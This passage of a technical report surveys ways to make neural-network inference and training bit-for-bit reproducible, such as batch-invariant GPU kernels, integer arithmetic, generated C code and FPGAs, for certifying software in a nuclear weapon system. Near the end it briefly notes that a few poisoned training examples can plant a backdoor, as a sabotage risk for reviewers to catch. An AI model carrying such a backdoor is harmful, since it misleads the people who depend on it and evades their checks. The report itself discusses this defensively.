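The easiest step is to switch on a framework's deterministic mode. PyTorch's version replaces atomic additions where possible, but it is designed only to make repeated runs with the same setup give the same output. The output can still change with the batch size or the chip.

The slowdown depends on the network. Thinking Machines considers the slowdown from avoiding atomic additions negligible for most operations but significant for a few, including scatter_add. Yang and colleagues add that deterministic mode stops PyTorch from searching for the fastest version of a summing kernel.

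PyTorch's deterministic mode can also miss a source of variation. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) describes a language model on NVIDIA's GH200, a chip of the H100's generation. When the researchers ran the model twice in the same process, only 30 per cent of token positions matched bit for bit, and the deterministic mode did not fix this. They traced the mismatches to an attention routine in cuDNN. After they disabled it, every position matched, even on different machines, and the model ran no slower. NVIDIA's documentation for an earlier version of cuDNN listed only training routines as non-repeatable, so a developer who relied on it could have missed this one.

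Some settings don't affect all of the code. For example, PyTorch has a setting that turns off TF32, a format that shortens numbers before multiplying. Cooper and colleagues used it, then ran kernels written in Triton, a widely used language for GPU programs. The kernels still used TF32 in all nine test cases, on all three GPUs, because Triton requires TF32 to be turned off separately for each operation.

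The model in the GH200 experiments was not batch-invariant either. Decoding requests together gave the same text as decoding them one at a time in only 20 of 32 cases.

### Kernels that ignore the batch size

Most operations in a language model are already batch-invariant because they handle each number separately. Thinking Machines had to rewrite the three that add numbers together: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

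Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, to keep their typical size steady. In a common form called RMSNorm, the kernel divides each number by

√((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n)

which requires one long sum per token. The batch-invariant kernel gives each token's whole sum to one of the GPU's processors. If there are more tokens than processors, each processor works through several in turn, and the order within each sum stays the same. If there are fewer, some processors sit idle, and the kernel accepts the waste instead of splitting the sums.

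For matrix multiplication, the kernel also keeps each sum on one processor. It must use the same tile size and the same Tensor Core instruction every time, since different instructions may add the products in different orders. This is inefficient for small batches, because an instruction designed for 256 rows does mostly useless work on a batch of 32. Thinking Machines' kernel, which it had not fully optimised, was about 20 per cent slower than cuBLAS.

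Attention is the hardest operation to rewrite. To produce a new token, the model sums contributions from all the earlier ones. This sum grows with the text and would take too long on a single processor, so kernels split it into pieces. In ordinary kernels the number of pieces varies with the batch, but Thinking Machines fixed the size of each piece. With a size of 256, the kernel always splits 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

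The software around the kernel must split prompts at the same boundaries. Servers process long prompts in chunks, and LMSYS gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts on a server that handles 8,192 tokens at a time. The first chunk fits all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. If the attention kernel works in pieces of 2,048 tokens, the cut falls inside a piece, at a point that depends on the length of the first prompt. SGLang's deterministic mode moves the cut back to token 2,048 of the second prompt.

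### What batch invariance costs

Thinking Machines timed a one-GPU server running a model with eight billion weights as it produced 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The standard software took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42, still 62 per cent longer than the standard software.

In September 2025, LMSYS measured smaller slowdowns with the same model in SGLang. The deterministic mode took 24 to 46 per cent longer with the two faster attention kernels, averaging 34 per cent, and 45 to 55 per cent longer with a third kernel. LMSYS presents its average as an improvement on the 62 per cent, but the comparison is rough because the two teams tested different workloads.

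According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek built both training and inference on deterministic, batch-invariant kernels so that the model's calculations would match bit for bit between the two. Its engineers replaced cuBLAS with their own matrix library and avoided split-K wherever they could. For attention, they wrote two kernels that add numbers in the same order, so both give the same result.

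DeepSeek describes the overhead of batch-invariant attention as negligible. Yang and colleagues note that DeepSeek also reports matrix multiplication at least as fast as ordinary split-K in most major cases. These are DeepSeek's own assessments, but they are consistent with LMSYS's view that most of the slowdown in SGLang came from kernels that had not yet been optimised.

Another approach uses the slow calculation only as a check. Cooper and colleagues describe LLM-42, a system that generates tokens with ordinary fast kernels, periodically recomputes them in a fixed order, and goes back if the two disagree. Only requests that require determinism need the extra computation. However, the running time depends on how many corrections the system makes, which would be awkward for a weapon's computer that must meet deadlines.

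### The current state of vLLM and SGLang

SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program for running language models, both offer a batch-invariant mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels the mode beta and lists about 40 models that the developers have checked. The mode runs on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100's generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel chips. It has a known gap when several GPUs share a model. If the size of the data they add together is not a multiple of 16 bytes, the software may use different methods of addition for different batch sizes.

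SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* includes a mixture-of-experts model among its examples, a type of model the first release did not support. With one of the main attention kernels, deterministic mode still cannot reuse stored results for text the model has already processed.

Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tested the first version of vLLM's batch-invariant mode on small models and found that none was batch-invariant. They did not test the model for which the developers had reported success. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes an automated vLLM test that fails intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs, even with batch invariance switched on, but passes on other hardware. An independent team would therefore have to test the mode with the exact model and GPU that the force will use, and repeat the tests enough times to catch intermittent faults.

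Detent, built by Xin and colleagues, stops the choice of kernel from varying by withholding information about the batch from the code that selects the kernel. Splitting a model across GPUs creates a separate problem, because each GPU computes part of a sum and the number of parts affects the rounding. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that batch-invariant kernels alone do not solve this problem. Xin and colleagues explain that the paper's remedy is to use the same addition tree for any number of GPUs.

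### Fixing the whole configuration

EigenAI, a service described by Alves and colleagues, combines deterministic kernels with strict control of the hardware and software that run them. Every machine that runs or checks a request must have the same model of GPU. The operators identify the software container by its hash, fix the versions of the driver and NVIDIA's toolkit, lock the GPU's clock speed, and turn off any software that picks kernels by timing them.

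The calculations run on llama.cpp, an open-source program with relatively little numerical code to audit. Alves and colleagues added kernels that combine partial sums in a fixed binary tree without atomic additions. The kernels reach 95 to 98 per cent of cuBLAS's speed on H100-class chips.

If the 10,000 matching H100 runs mentioned earlier were independent, they would on their own show only that the mismatch rate is below about 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. The fixed order of addition is a reason to expect a much lower rate. EigenAI offers batch invariance on one platform and avoids the cross-platform problem by forbidding other chips.

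### The same bits on different chips

LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues, stores most weights in 16 bits to save memory but converts them to 32 bits before each multiplication and calculates in single precision. This makes flipped tokens rare, as the earlier comparison showed, but the bits still differ because cuBLAS adds in a different order on each chip. Cooper and colleagues compared an A100 with an L40S and found that the margin between the top two tokens had identical bits at only 4 per cent of positions. LayerCast is also slow, because reading weights takes up much of the time needed to generate text, and LayerCast writes a 32-bit copy of them to memory and reads it back.

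Cooper and colleagues built ReproFuse to fix the order as well. It converts each weight inside the multiplication kernel, so it never stores a 32-bit copy. Instead of Tensor Cores, it uses ordinary fused multiply-add instructions, whose results the IEEE 754 standard specifies to the last bit. The shape of the matrices determines the tile size and where the kernel cuts long sums, so the number of processors on the chip has no effect. A second kernel then adds the pieces from first to last. Batches of up to 64 use the same settings, so the kernels are batch-invariant within that range. A batch of 65 uses different settings, so the bits can change.

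The kernels that matched on all three GPUs in the earlier comparison were ReproFuse's. Complete models nearly matched too. Across 12 combinations of model and problem set, only one problem produced different tokens on different GPUs, because two tokens tied exactly on the H100 but not on the other two GPUs. The team traced the difference to the attention kernel, which ReproFuse doesn't replace.

The token margins show more of the remaining variation. They matched bit for bit at 98.4 per cent of positions between the A100 and the L40S, but at only 9.6 per cent in comparisons with the H100. ReproFuse guarantees identical bits for most of a model's arithmetic, but not for its final output.

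The team also removed ReproFuse's restrictions one at a time to see what each one cost:

| Restriction | Effect on the speed of matrix multiplication |
|---|---|
| No Tensor Cores | 2.4 times slower than TF32 when generating text, 5.6 times slower when processing a prompt |
| No timed search for the fastest settings | Typically 1.4% slower, 22% at worst |
| Fixed order instead of atomic additions | Typically 4% faster |
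| Same settings for batches of up to 64 | On the A100 and H100, retuning would be 5% to 25% faster for batches of up to 16 and 2% to 9% faster for 32 |

Fixing the order therefore slows inference only slightly, and most of the slowdown comes from giving up Tensor Cores. A developer who needs identical bits on only one type of chip can keep using Tensor Cores. Even without them, ReproFuse was 1.2 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, which doesn't use them either. In principle, the same approach should work on any chip that follows IEEE 754, but the team hasn't tested it on another manufacturer's hardware.

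RepDL, a library that Yang and colleagues summarise, is designed to produce identical bits across machines in both training and inference. It fixes the order of operations and enforces correct rounding, so each function returns the representable number closest to the exact answer. Correct rounding matters for functions such as the exponential in softmax because IEEE 754 does not require libraries to round exponentials correctly, and two libraries can differ in the last digit even if they add in the same order.

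### Sums that come out the same in any order

An exact accumulator removes the need to fix the order of addition. It is a running total wide enough to hold every digit of every term, so the computer rounds only once, at the end. The earlier bfloat16 sum of 256, 1, 1 and 1 comes to 259 in any order, and then rounds to 260.

The drawback of an exact accumulator is its width, which Yang and colleagues put at 2,098 bits for a plain sum of 64-bit numbers and 4,288 bits for a dot product. They also describe the Ozaki scheme, which splits each number into 8-bit integers that a GPU can multiply and add exactly. Both methods take several times as much work as ordinary arithmetic.

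Reproducible summation takes less computation than exact summation. Before adding, the program cuts off every term at the same digit position, chosen so that the additions need no rounding. The total is slightly inexact but is the same whatever the order of the additions. All these methods cover only sums and products, so a network's other functions would still need correct rounding.

### Proving that a compiled kernel keeps its order

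Compilers can change the order of addition, so a developer also needs evidence about the compiled code. Triton normally adds the numbers that each thread holds from left to right, and the kernel's settings decide which numbers those are. Yang and colleagues changed the compiler so that the order depends only on each number's position in the list. Eight numbers always become

((a₁ + a₂) + (a₃ + a₄)) + ((a₅ + a₆) + (a₇ + a₈))

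whichever threads hold them. The team timed 27 kernels on two types of GPU, and 19 ran within 10 per cent of the speed they reached when the compiler could choose any order.

The team's checker compares compiled kernels without running them. It reads their assembly code, the last readable form before machine code, and works out which numbers each addition combines. It then reduces each kernel's calculation to a short signature, ignoring differences that cannot affect the result, such as a + b instead of b + a. If two signatures match, the kernels should return the same bits for every input, which testing alone could not establish. Yang and colleagues tried the checker on 51,152 compiled versions of 47 kernels. Whenever two versions had matching signatures, their outputs matched in every trial.

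The checker often fails to recognise equivalent kernels, especially for attention. It correctly put all 6,304 versions of one matrix multiplication in a single group. But it split 2,720 versions of an attention kernel into 2,655 groups, even though their outputs fell into only 266 groups.

Such a checker could help when a rebuild produces a different file from the certified one. The Department of the Air Force suggests comparing intermediate build steps in that case, such as the assembly code. However, the proof extends only as far as the assembly code. NVIDIA's assembler then turns that code into machine code, and Yang and colleagues warn that it may reorder additions. Their checker does not read machine code, whose format NVIDIA does not document.

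### The methods compared

| Method | Guarantee it reaches | Conditions | Measured cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's deterministic mode | Run-to-run determinism, with gaps | Same release, platform and device | Varies by operation | Missed a cuDNN routine on the GH200 |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Batch invariance | Same chip and software | 24% to 62% more running time | 1,000 identical answers, but failures in some vLLM tests |
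| DeepSeek-V4's kernels | Batch invariance | Same chip and software | Negligible for attention, according to DeepSeek | Developer's own report |
| EigenAI | Batch invariance on all machines with the same GPU | Same driver, toolkit and container | 2% to 5% of matrix multiplication speed | Every output matched over 10,000 runs |
| LayerCast | None, though tokens almost always match across chips | Single-precision arithmetic | Twice the weight data to read, compared with 16 bits | Up to 0.51% of answers differed |
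| ReproFuse | Cross-platform reproducibility for linear layers only | Fixed settings, no Tensor Cores | Multiplication 2.4 to 5.6 times slower than TF32 | Identical bits on three GPU generations |
| RepDL | Cross-platform reproducibility | Fixed order and correct rounding | No figure from Yang and colleagues | Design only |
| Exact accumulators | Cross-platform reproducibility for sums | Correct rounding elsewhere | Several times the work | Follows from exact arithmetic |
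| Static checker | Proof that two kernels give the same bits | Assembler preserves the order | None while the network runs | No false match among 51,152 versions |

Most of these drawbacks matter more to a company running a server than to a weapon designer. A server has to answer as many requests as possible, but a fault detector in a weapon only has to meet its deadline. If the detector normally takes five milliseconds and its deadline is fifty, it can run five times slower and still finish in time.

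### Can the developer review the source code?

Under paragraph 8.2.9 of the Department of the Air Force's manual, a developer may use open-source or commercial software only if the source code is available and the developer has fully reviewed it to the level that certification requires. A standard GPU program relies on cuBLAS and cuDNN, which are closed-source, so it would fail this test unless NVIDIA let the developer review their code. NVIDIA could do this in confidence, since "available" need not mean public. Otherwise, the developer would have to replace the libraries or obtain a deviation.

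Yang and colleagues found an error in cuBLAS of the kind a review might catch. They multiplied matrices filled with ones, so every entry in the result should have equalled the number of terms in its sum. On two recent chips, one cuBLAS routine returned 8,640 for sums of 8,648 terms, because it divided the work into blocks of 64 terms and left out the last eight. The same error occurs on every run, so repeating the calculation and comparing the bits would not reveal it. PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication doesn't use this routine, but a program that calls cuBLAS directly might.

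DeepSeek has shown that cuBLAS can be replaced, and Yang and colleagues' reconstruction offers a way to do it without changing the output. They had to find where cuBLAS splits each sum into pieces. They used a sum made up of zeros, except for a tiny number at the start and a pair of large numbers, 1,024 and −1,024, whose position they varied. When the pair was in the same piece as the tiny number, rounding erased the tiny number and the result was zero. When the pair was in a later piece, it cancelled out separately and the result was the tiny number. For one sum of 576 terms, they found three pieces of 192 terms each.

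On one GPU, the resulting Triton kernels matched cuBLAS for all but 60 of 110,813 matrix shapes, and the error described above explained all 60 mismatches. For large multiplications, the kernels ran at 56 to 93 per cent of cuBLAS's speed, similar to Triton kernels with no fixed order. A developer could therefore replace cuBLAS with kernels that reviewers can read, and the results of earlier tests would still hold except where the error had affected them.

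Triton might not be acceptable either, because paragraph 9.2.2 requires a mature, standardised programming language, specifically Ada, C or C++. The developer might have to rewrite the kernels in CUDA C++, NVIDIA's extended version of C++, and the Safety Center would have to decide whether the extensions are acceptable. The developer would also have to review any open-source software around the kernels, which favours a small program such as llama.cpp over a large framework such as PyTorch. EigenAI's version of llama.cpp would need further changes because it still uses cuBLAS for some operations.

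Compilers and assemblers are less of an obstacle, since the manual does not require certification for development tools. They should be mature and come from a reputable supplier, and the developer must obtain them in a way that prevents anyone from inserting malicious code, for instance by hiding from the supplier that the tools are for a nuclear weapon system. Hiding this would be harder if the developer had already asked NVIDIA for confidential access to its libraries, because NVIDIA also supplies the assembler.

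The GPU's driver may be the most difficult part. It doesn't count as a development tool because it runs on the weapon's computer. Writing a replacement would require detailed knowledge of the hardware. Paragraph 8.2.9 makes an exception for real-time operating systems that meet separate requirements, including at least five years on the market. The exception might cover a GPU driver from the operating system's manufacturer, but any other driver must meet the manual's ordinary requirements. If reviewers couldn't review the driver and it didn't qualify for the exception, the program office would need a deviation, even if reviewers could read the source code of every kernel.

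## Do integer arithmetic, generated C code or programmable chips avoid the problem?

A small network does not need a GPU, so its developer can often avoid the closed-source libraries and drivers. The developer could run the network in whole-number arithmetic, translate it into ordinary C for a simple processor, or turn it into a circuit on a programmable chip. All three methods can produce the same bits on every machine, but engineers have mostly demonstrated this on networks thousands of times smaller than a large language model.

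### Why whole numbers add up the same way in any order

The order of addition affects a floating-point sum because the computer rounds after each addition. Adding integers requires no rounding, so every order gives the same total, as long as no running total becomes too large for the bits that hold it.

An 8-bit integer can range from −128 to 127. Some instructions saturate, which means that they replace any larger result with 127. Order then matters again:

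(100 + 100) − 100 = 127 − 100 = 27

100 + (100 − 100) = 100 + 0 = 100

Other instructions wrap round, so that 100 + 100 becomes −56 in signed 8-bit arithmetic. Wrapping gives the same total whatever the order of addition, but that total is wrong if the true one is outside the integer's range. C leaves the result of signed integer overflow undefined, so it can depend on the compiler. A developer would therefore need to prove that overflow cannot happen.

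Overflow is easy to rule out for 8-bit numbers. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384, and a signed 32-bit total can hold 131,071 such products, far more than the 4,096 in the earlier dot product. With 16-bit numbers, two of the largest possible products already overflow a 32-bit total. *Towards Practical Real-Time Neural Video Compression* (2025) uses 16-bit numbers with a 32-bit total and reports that no overflow occurred, which is weaker evidence than a proof. A weapon's developer could use a 64-bit total or calculate the largest possible sum from the frozen weights to check that it fits in 32 bits.

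Without overflow, even atomic additions on a GPU give the same total every time.

### A dot product in integers

To quantise a network is to replace its numbers with integers on a fixed scale. For the textbook unit with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, multiplying by 128 and rounding gives 26, 38 and 115. The inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 become 64, 77 and 13. The products carry the factor of 128 twice, so the bias of 0.5 becomes 0.5 × 128 × 128 = 8,192. The sum is

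1,664 + 2,926 + 1,495 + 8,192 = 14,277

which represents 0.8714, compared with 0.87 in the original.

The next layer takes numbers on the original scale, so the program must divide the total by 128, which gives 111.54. Shifting the binary digits seven places to the right drops the fraction and gives 111, while rounding to the nearest integer gives 112. For negative numbers, the usual right shift turns −111.54 into −112, but integer division in C gives −111. Two integer programs match only if they use the same rule at every such step.

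*Towards Practical Lossless Neural Compression for LiDAR Point Clouds* (2026) fixes this step by multiplying each total by a precomputed integer and shifting the result right by a fixed number of places. It also calculates softmax entirely in integers. The video system replaces the sigmoid function with a table of its outputs for all 65,536 possible 16-bit inputs.

A network with integer weights doesn't necessarily use integer arithmetic. Many language models store their weights as integers to save memory but convert them back to floating point before multiplying, so rounding still occurs. Different rescaling rules may also help explain why, in *Is INT8 Portable?*, devices with different kernels gave different results for some images even though they ran the same 8-bit file.

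### What quantising costs in accuracy

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, measured the cost for a network that estimates an aircraft's weight. They first worked out that its output could change by up to 0.008 without breaking any of its accuracy requirements. They then ran 4,288 test cases in several number formats:

| Format | Largest change in the output | Within the limit? |
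|---|---|---|
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No |
| FP16 | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16 | 0.02 | No |

The change from using 16-bit integers was tiny compared with the network's own average error of 0.053. A second network, which calculates the loads on an aircraft, also passed with 16-bit integers but failed with 14-bit ones.

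The independent team would analyse the integer version, so any loss of accuracy would show up in the team's tests, unlike rounding differences that appear only on a later chip.

### How image compression came to depend on exact agreement

Engineers who compress images with neural networks have long needed the sender's and receiver's computations to agree bit for bit. The sender's network predicts the probability of each possible value of the next piece of data, and more likely values get shorter codes. The receiver runs the same network to recover the probabilities.

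In arithmetic coding, a common way of doing this, each possible value gets a slice of the interval from 0 to 1, and the compressed file is a number inside the right slice. *Investigating the Fundamental Limit* (Armstrong, 2026) gives the example of a probability that an H100 calculates as 0.3333334 and an RTX 4090 as 0.33333333. If the slice starts at 0 and the file's number is 0.33333335, it lies inside the sender's slice but outside the receiver's. The receiver decodes the wrong value, and because later predictions depend on earlier values, the rest of the file is lost.

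Ballé, Johnston and Minnen (2019), in *Integer Networks for Data Compression with Latent-Variable Models*, reported that this failure was common when the two sides used different hardware or software. They replaced the floating-point network with an integer one, which let different platforms decode each other's images reliably. As *Generalized Gaussian Model for Learned Image Compression* (2024) explains, the network outputs an integer that points to an entry in a table of precomputed probabilities, so neither side has to calculate a probability in floating point.

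According to *Device Interoperability for Learned Image Compression with Weights and Activations Quantization* (2022), performance fell when the whole model used integers, so Ballé and colleagues suggested using them only in the part that predicts probabilities. A small error in the part that redraws the picture changes the picture only slightly. A fault detector has no equivalent part, since every layer contributes to the decision.

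*Effortless Cross-Platform Video Codec* (2023) describes how later teams learned to convert networks after training. The 2025 video system needs no retraining. *Towards Practical Compression of 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) describes how the approach spread to laser scans and three-dimensional scenes. It also mentions an alternative in which the sender keeps using floating point and transmits extra data to correct mismatches.

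Armstrong's solution for language models is to round the logits to a coarser scale. This makes mismatches rarer but cannot rule them out, because two nearly equal logits can still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

### Turning a network into plain C

*ACETONE* presents a program that translates a trained network into C code for safety-critical systems. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, explain that the code runs the layers one after another and stores their results in fixed-size arrays. The loops have fixed lengths, so a separate tool can calculate a bound on the running time. The loops also fix the order of additions in every sum.

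A fixed order of operations is almost enough to make floating-point results identical on different processors that follow the IEEE 754 standard. The developer must also stop the compiler from fusing multiplications with additions. Valot and colleagues warn that some processors hold intermediate results with extra digits and round them if the compiler moves them to memory.

CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it generates preserves the meaning of the source program, including its floating-point operations. The proof doesn't cover the assembler, or library functions such as the exponential. A fault detector can avoid the exponential by using ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, in its inner layers and leaving the sigmoid out of its last layer. The sigmoid exceeds 0.5 exactly when its input exceeds 0, so the program can test that input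 directly. Such a detector would need only addition, multiplication and comparison, and should give the same bits on any processor that follows the floating-point standard, without being quantised.

The generated code agrees closely with the original networks. The first two rows of the table come from De Albuquerque Silva's early tests in *Automatic predictable C code generation of machine learning models for avionics systems*. The weight counts follow from the layer sizes given there.

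| Network | Largest difference from the original | Bound on running time |
|---|---|---|
| About 28,000 weights, integers | 0 | 91 million cycles |
| About 22,000 weights, single precision | 0.00000006 | 270 million cycles |
| Aircraft loads, single precision | 0.0000007 | Not part of the test |
| Image network based on GoogLeNet | "Very close" | 29 billion cycles |

A processor running at a billion cycles a second would take up to 0.09 seconds for the first network and 29 seconds for the last. The bound for the image network is for a simple chip, and a modern processor needs far fewer cycles.

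Aït-Aïssa and colleagues also divided the image network among four processor cores. Each core calculates whole layers and waits for a signal before reading another core's results, so the order of addition within a layer stays the same whichever core finishes first. The developers fix the division of work before compiling, which should satisfy the Air Force's ban on assigning cores at run time. The gain was only 8 per cent, because two early layers take up most of the running time and the method doesn't split them.

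The small differences from the original network matter less for certification than they might seem. Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023), in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, treated exact reproduction of the trained network on the aircraft's computer as the goal. Valot and colleagues later called this a hard constraint, because it can mean reverse-engineering a particular version of the training software. A weapon's developer could avoid the problem by giving the independent team the C program to analyse. The team would then have to run its accuracy tests on the C program instead of the original network.

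C code also fits the Department of the Air Force's manual much better than GPU software does. C is one of the manual's approved languages, and reviewers can read every line. If the developer writes the weights into the source code as constants, the team's rebuild will reproduce both the program and the weights, and the bit-for-bit comparison will cover both. Paragraph 9.3.1 requires constants to be in memory that the program cannot overwrite. However, the generator would need some changes because its code puts the final result in a global variable, which any part of a program can change, and paragraph 8.15.2 prohibits global variables.

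### Building the network as a circuit

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose circuits an engineer can configure after manufacture by loading a programming file. The free tool hls4ml, which began in particle physics, converts trained networks to run on these chips. It reads the network and writes C++ code, which a vendor's compiler translates into a hardware description language that specifies a circuit (Schulte, Ramhorst and colleagues, *hls4ml*, 2025). It also automates the vendor software that arranges the circuit on the chip and produces the programming file (*Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)*, 2026).

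These circuits normally use fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed position for the binary point. The compiler may rearrange multiplications to make the circuit faster, but this does not change the result as long as the running totals have enough bits. hls4ml can choose a safe width automatically. For functions such as the sigmoid, it precomputes a table, usually of about 2,000 entries.

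Developers can check the conversion bit for bit. If every number in the trained network has a fixed-point format, hls4ml works out the range of values at each step and gives the circuit enough bits to reproduce the network exactly. Schulte and colleagues note that the training software imitates fixed-point numbers in floating point, so the comparison is unreliable for numbers with more bits than the floating-point format can hold exactly (24 in single precision). A developer could instead compare the circuit with a reference program that uses integer arithmetic.

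An FPGA would also make it easier to replace an obsolete chip, because the new chip would need a different programming file but should give the same output bits.

### What the manual requires of programmable logic

Chapter 10 of the Department of the Air Force's manual sets rules for FPGAs and similar chips. Under paragraph 10.4.3, the independent team must verify that the programming file matches the hardware description it came from. This check is required ("shall"), whereas the equivalent rebuild for ordinary software is only recommended ("should"). The manual's example is a comparison of netlists, which list a circuit's components and connections. Comparing the logic makes sense because two programming files can place the same circuit differently on the chip.

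For a neural network, this check starts too late, because software has already translated the network twice, first into C++ and then into a hardware description of the circuit. An error or sabotage in either translation could change a weight before the comparison begins. The developer could check the translations by running many inputs through both the quantised network and a simulation of the circuit and requiring the outputs to match bit for bit, but this would not prove that they match for every input.

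Paragraph 10.4.1 requires the weapon system to check the programming file for unauthorised changes each time it loads. A developer can meet this requirement by using a chip that permanently retains its file, which the Safety Center prefers. The weights would then be physically fixed.

The manual places no restrictions on configuration memory because an incorrect configuration "generally makes the Programmable Logic Device inoperable". That assumption is doubtful for neural networks on reprogrammable chips. In hls4ml's fastest designs, the weights are part of the multiplier circuits, so a flipped configuration bit might change one weight and make the scores slightly wrong while the rest of the network works normally. A permanently programmed chip would reduce this risk.

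Developers can also manufacture the circuit as a custom chip, which hls4ml supports. The team must then verify that the finished chip is logically equivalent to its source, and should use more sophisticated methods to check that nobody added logic after the design went to the manufacturer.

### How large the network can be

In *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems* (2023), the French research institute ANITI lists no network for the C generator larger than AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with about 60 million weights. ANITI notes that the generated code was not very efficient for convolutions, which make up most of the computation in such networks. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues also identify the computer's memory as a limit.

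FPGA networks are usually small too, because hls4ml keeps the whole network on the chip. Schulte and colleagues report that compiling one small image classifier took seven hours, or three when they split it into parts, and that very large networks can fail to compile.

The Qwen3 model that gave 80 different answers about Richard Feynman has 235 billion weights, roughly 4,000 times as many as AlexNet and eight million times as many as the integer network in the table. At one byte each, they would fill 235 gigabytes. The model uses about 22 billion weights for each token. A single core that did one multiplication per cycle, at a billion cycles a second, would need about 22 seconds per token, or about six hours for a 1,000-token answer.

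Integer arithmetic itself has no such size limit. A GPU could run a large language model in integers, and the order of addition would not affect the result. The developers would need integer versions of every operation, including attention and normalisation, and a quantised model accurate enough for its task. They would also still have to certify a GPU, with a driver that reviewers may not be able to read.

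## Can an independent team retrain the network and get the same weights?

Integer arithmetic and generated C code can make a finished network return the same bits on every machine, but they don't show where its weights came from. The Air Force recommends that the independent team finish its check by regenerating the software from its source and comparing the result with the delivered file. How useful this step is for a neural network depends on what counts as the source.

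### What is a network's source?

One option is to build from the weights file instead of retraining the network. The Department of the Air Force counts data files as software, so a team that compiles a C program containing the weights and gets a matching file has followed the recommendation. Conventional programs also contain numbers from outside, such as calibration constants measured in a laboratory, and nobody repeats the measurements when rebuilding the program. The team would judge the weights the same way it judges those constants, by testing and analysis.

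The other answer is the training data and the training program, which produce the weights much as compiling source code produces machine code. However, it is unclear whether training counts as the kind of automatic translation that the manual covers.

The purpose of the rebuild is a better argument for the second answer. Rebuilding conventional software links a program that people can't easily read to source code that an engineer can read and check for sabotage. Compiling a weights file into a program provides no such link, because an engineer can't find sabotage by reading a list of weights.

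This matters most in an NSCCA, which includes a search for sabotage. An attacker could give a network a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a few training examples are enough to plant one.

The first answer fits the manual's wording better, and the second fits its purpose. Under the second answer, the team would have to repeat the training. The developer could supply the data, but the team would have to get the training software from its original suppliers wherever possible.

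An independent team could not retrain most language models and get the same weights, because companies that publish a model's weights often keep some of the training data and methods private. If a developer trained one of these models further for a military task, the team could repeat only the further training.

### Why training runs differ

At each step of training, the program measures the network's error on a batch of examples. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers to compute the gradient, which describes how much a small change in each weight would change the error. An algorithm called the optimiser uses the gradient to adjust the weights.

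Some of the variation is deliberate, because random choices help a network learn. The rest comes from software and hardware. The table lists the causes and remedies given in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) and those that Donaghy and colleagues encountered in a large training run.

| Cause | What varies | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
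| Initial weights | Training starts from random numbers | Fix the seed |
| Data order | The program shuffles the examples, and parallel loading can change their order again | Fix the seed and define one order in advance |
| Augmentation | The program randomly crops or distorts the examples | Fix the seed |
| Dropout | The program sets random values to zero at each step | Fix the seed, or leave dropout out |
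| Atomic additions in the backward pass | Threads add to a gradient in the order they finish | Add the parts in a fixed order |
| Autotuning | The library picks whichever kernel measures as fastest | Allow only repeatable kernels and record the choice |
| Number of machines | The data order and the grouping of additions | Make both independent of the number of machines |
| Restarts after failures | The program can lose its place in the data | Save its place, the random generator's state and the optimiser's state |

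A second team that uses the same seed will get the same random numbers only if it trains on the same type of chip. Donaghy and colleagues point out that Apple GPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and ordinary processors each have their own random number generator. Their remedy is a generator that calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence.

### How a difference in the last digit grows

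Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so an early difference affects every later step. Suppose that two runs differ by one part in ten million and that each step widens the gap by 1 per cent. After n steps the gap is

0.0000001 × 1.01^n

which reaches 1 after about 1,620 steps. Real gaps do not grow this steadily, but a large training run has tens of thousands of steps.

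*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) reports that image classifiers trained with all seeds fixed came out the same every time. Slightly changing one initial weight made pairs of short training runs disagree on 7.0 to 7.5 per cent of predictions. Changes made later in training had less effect.

Summers and Dinneen reported in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* that every source of variation made networks differ by a similar amount. They attributed this to the instability of training, which amplifies any disturbance.

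Language models behave similarly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers trained sets of five models with 300 million weights and measured the spread in their final error. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. If the two effects simply added up as independent errors do, varying both would give

√(0.0076² + 0.0072²) ≈ 0.0105

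but the measured figure was 0.0082. Five models give only a rough estimate, but the result suggests that removing one source of variation achieves little while another remains.

### Fixed seeds on ordinary software

Pham and colleagues trained an image classifier 16 times on the same GPU with the same seeds, data, settings and library versions. Its overall accuracy ranged from 77.3 to 80.2 per cent, but its accuracy on pictures of camels, the class with the largest spread, ranged from 38.1 to 90.5 per cent. Of 901 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 83.8 per cent were unaware or unsure that software and hardware could cause any such variation.

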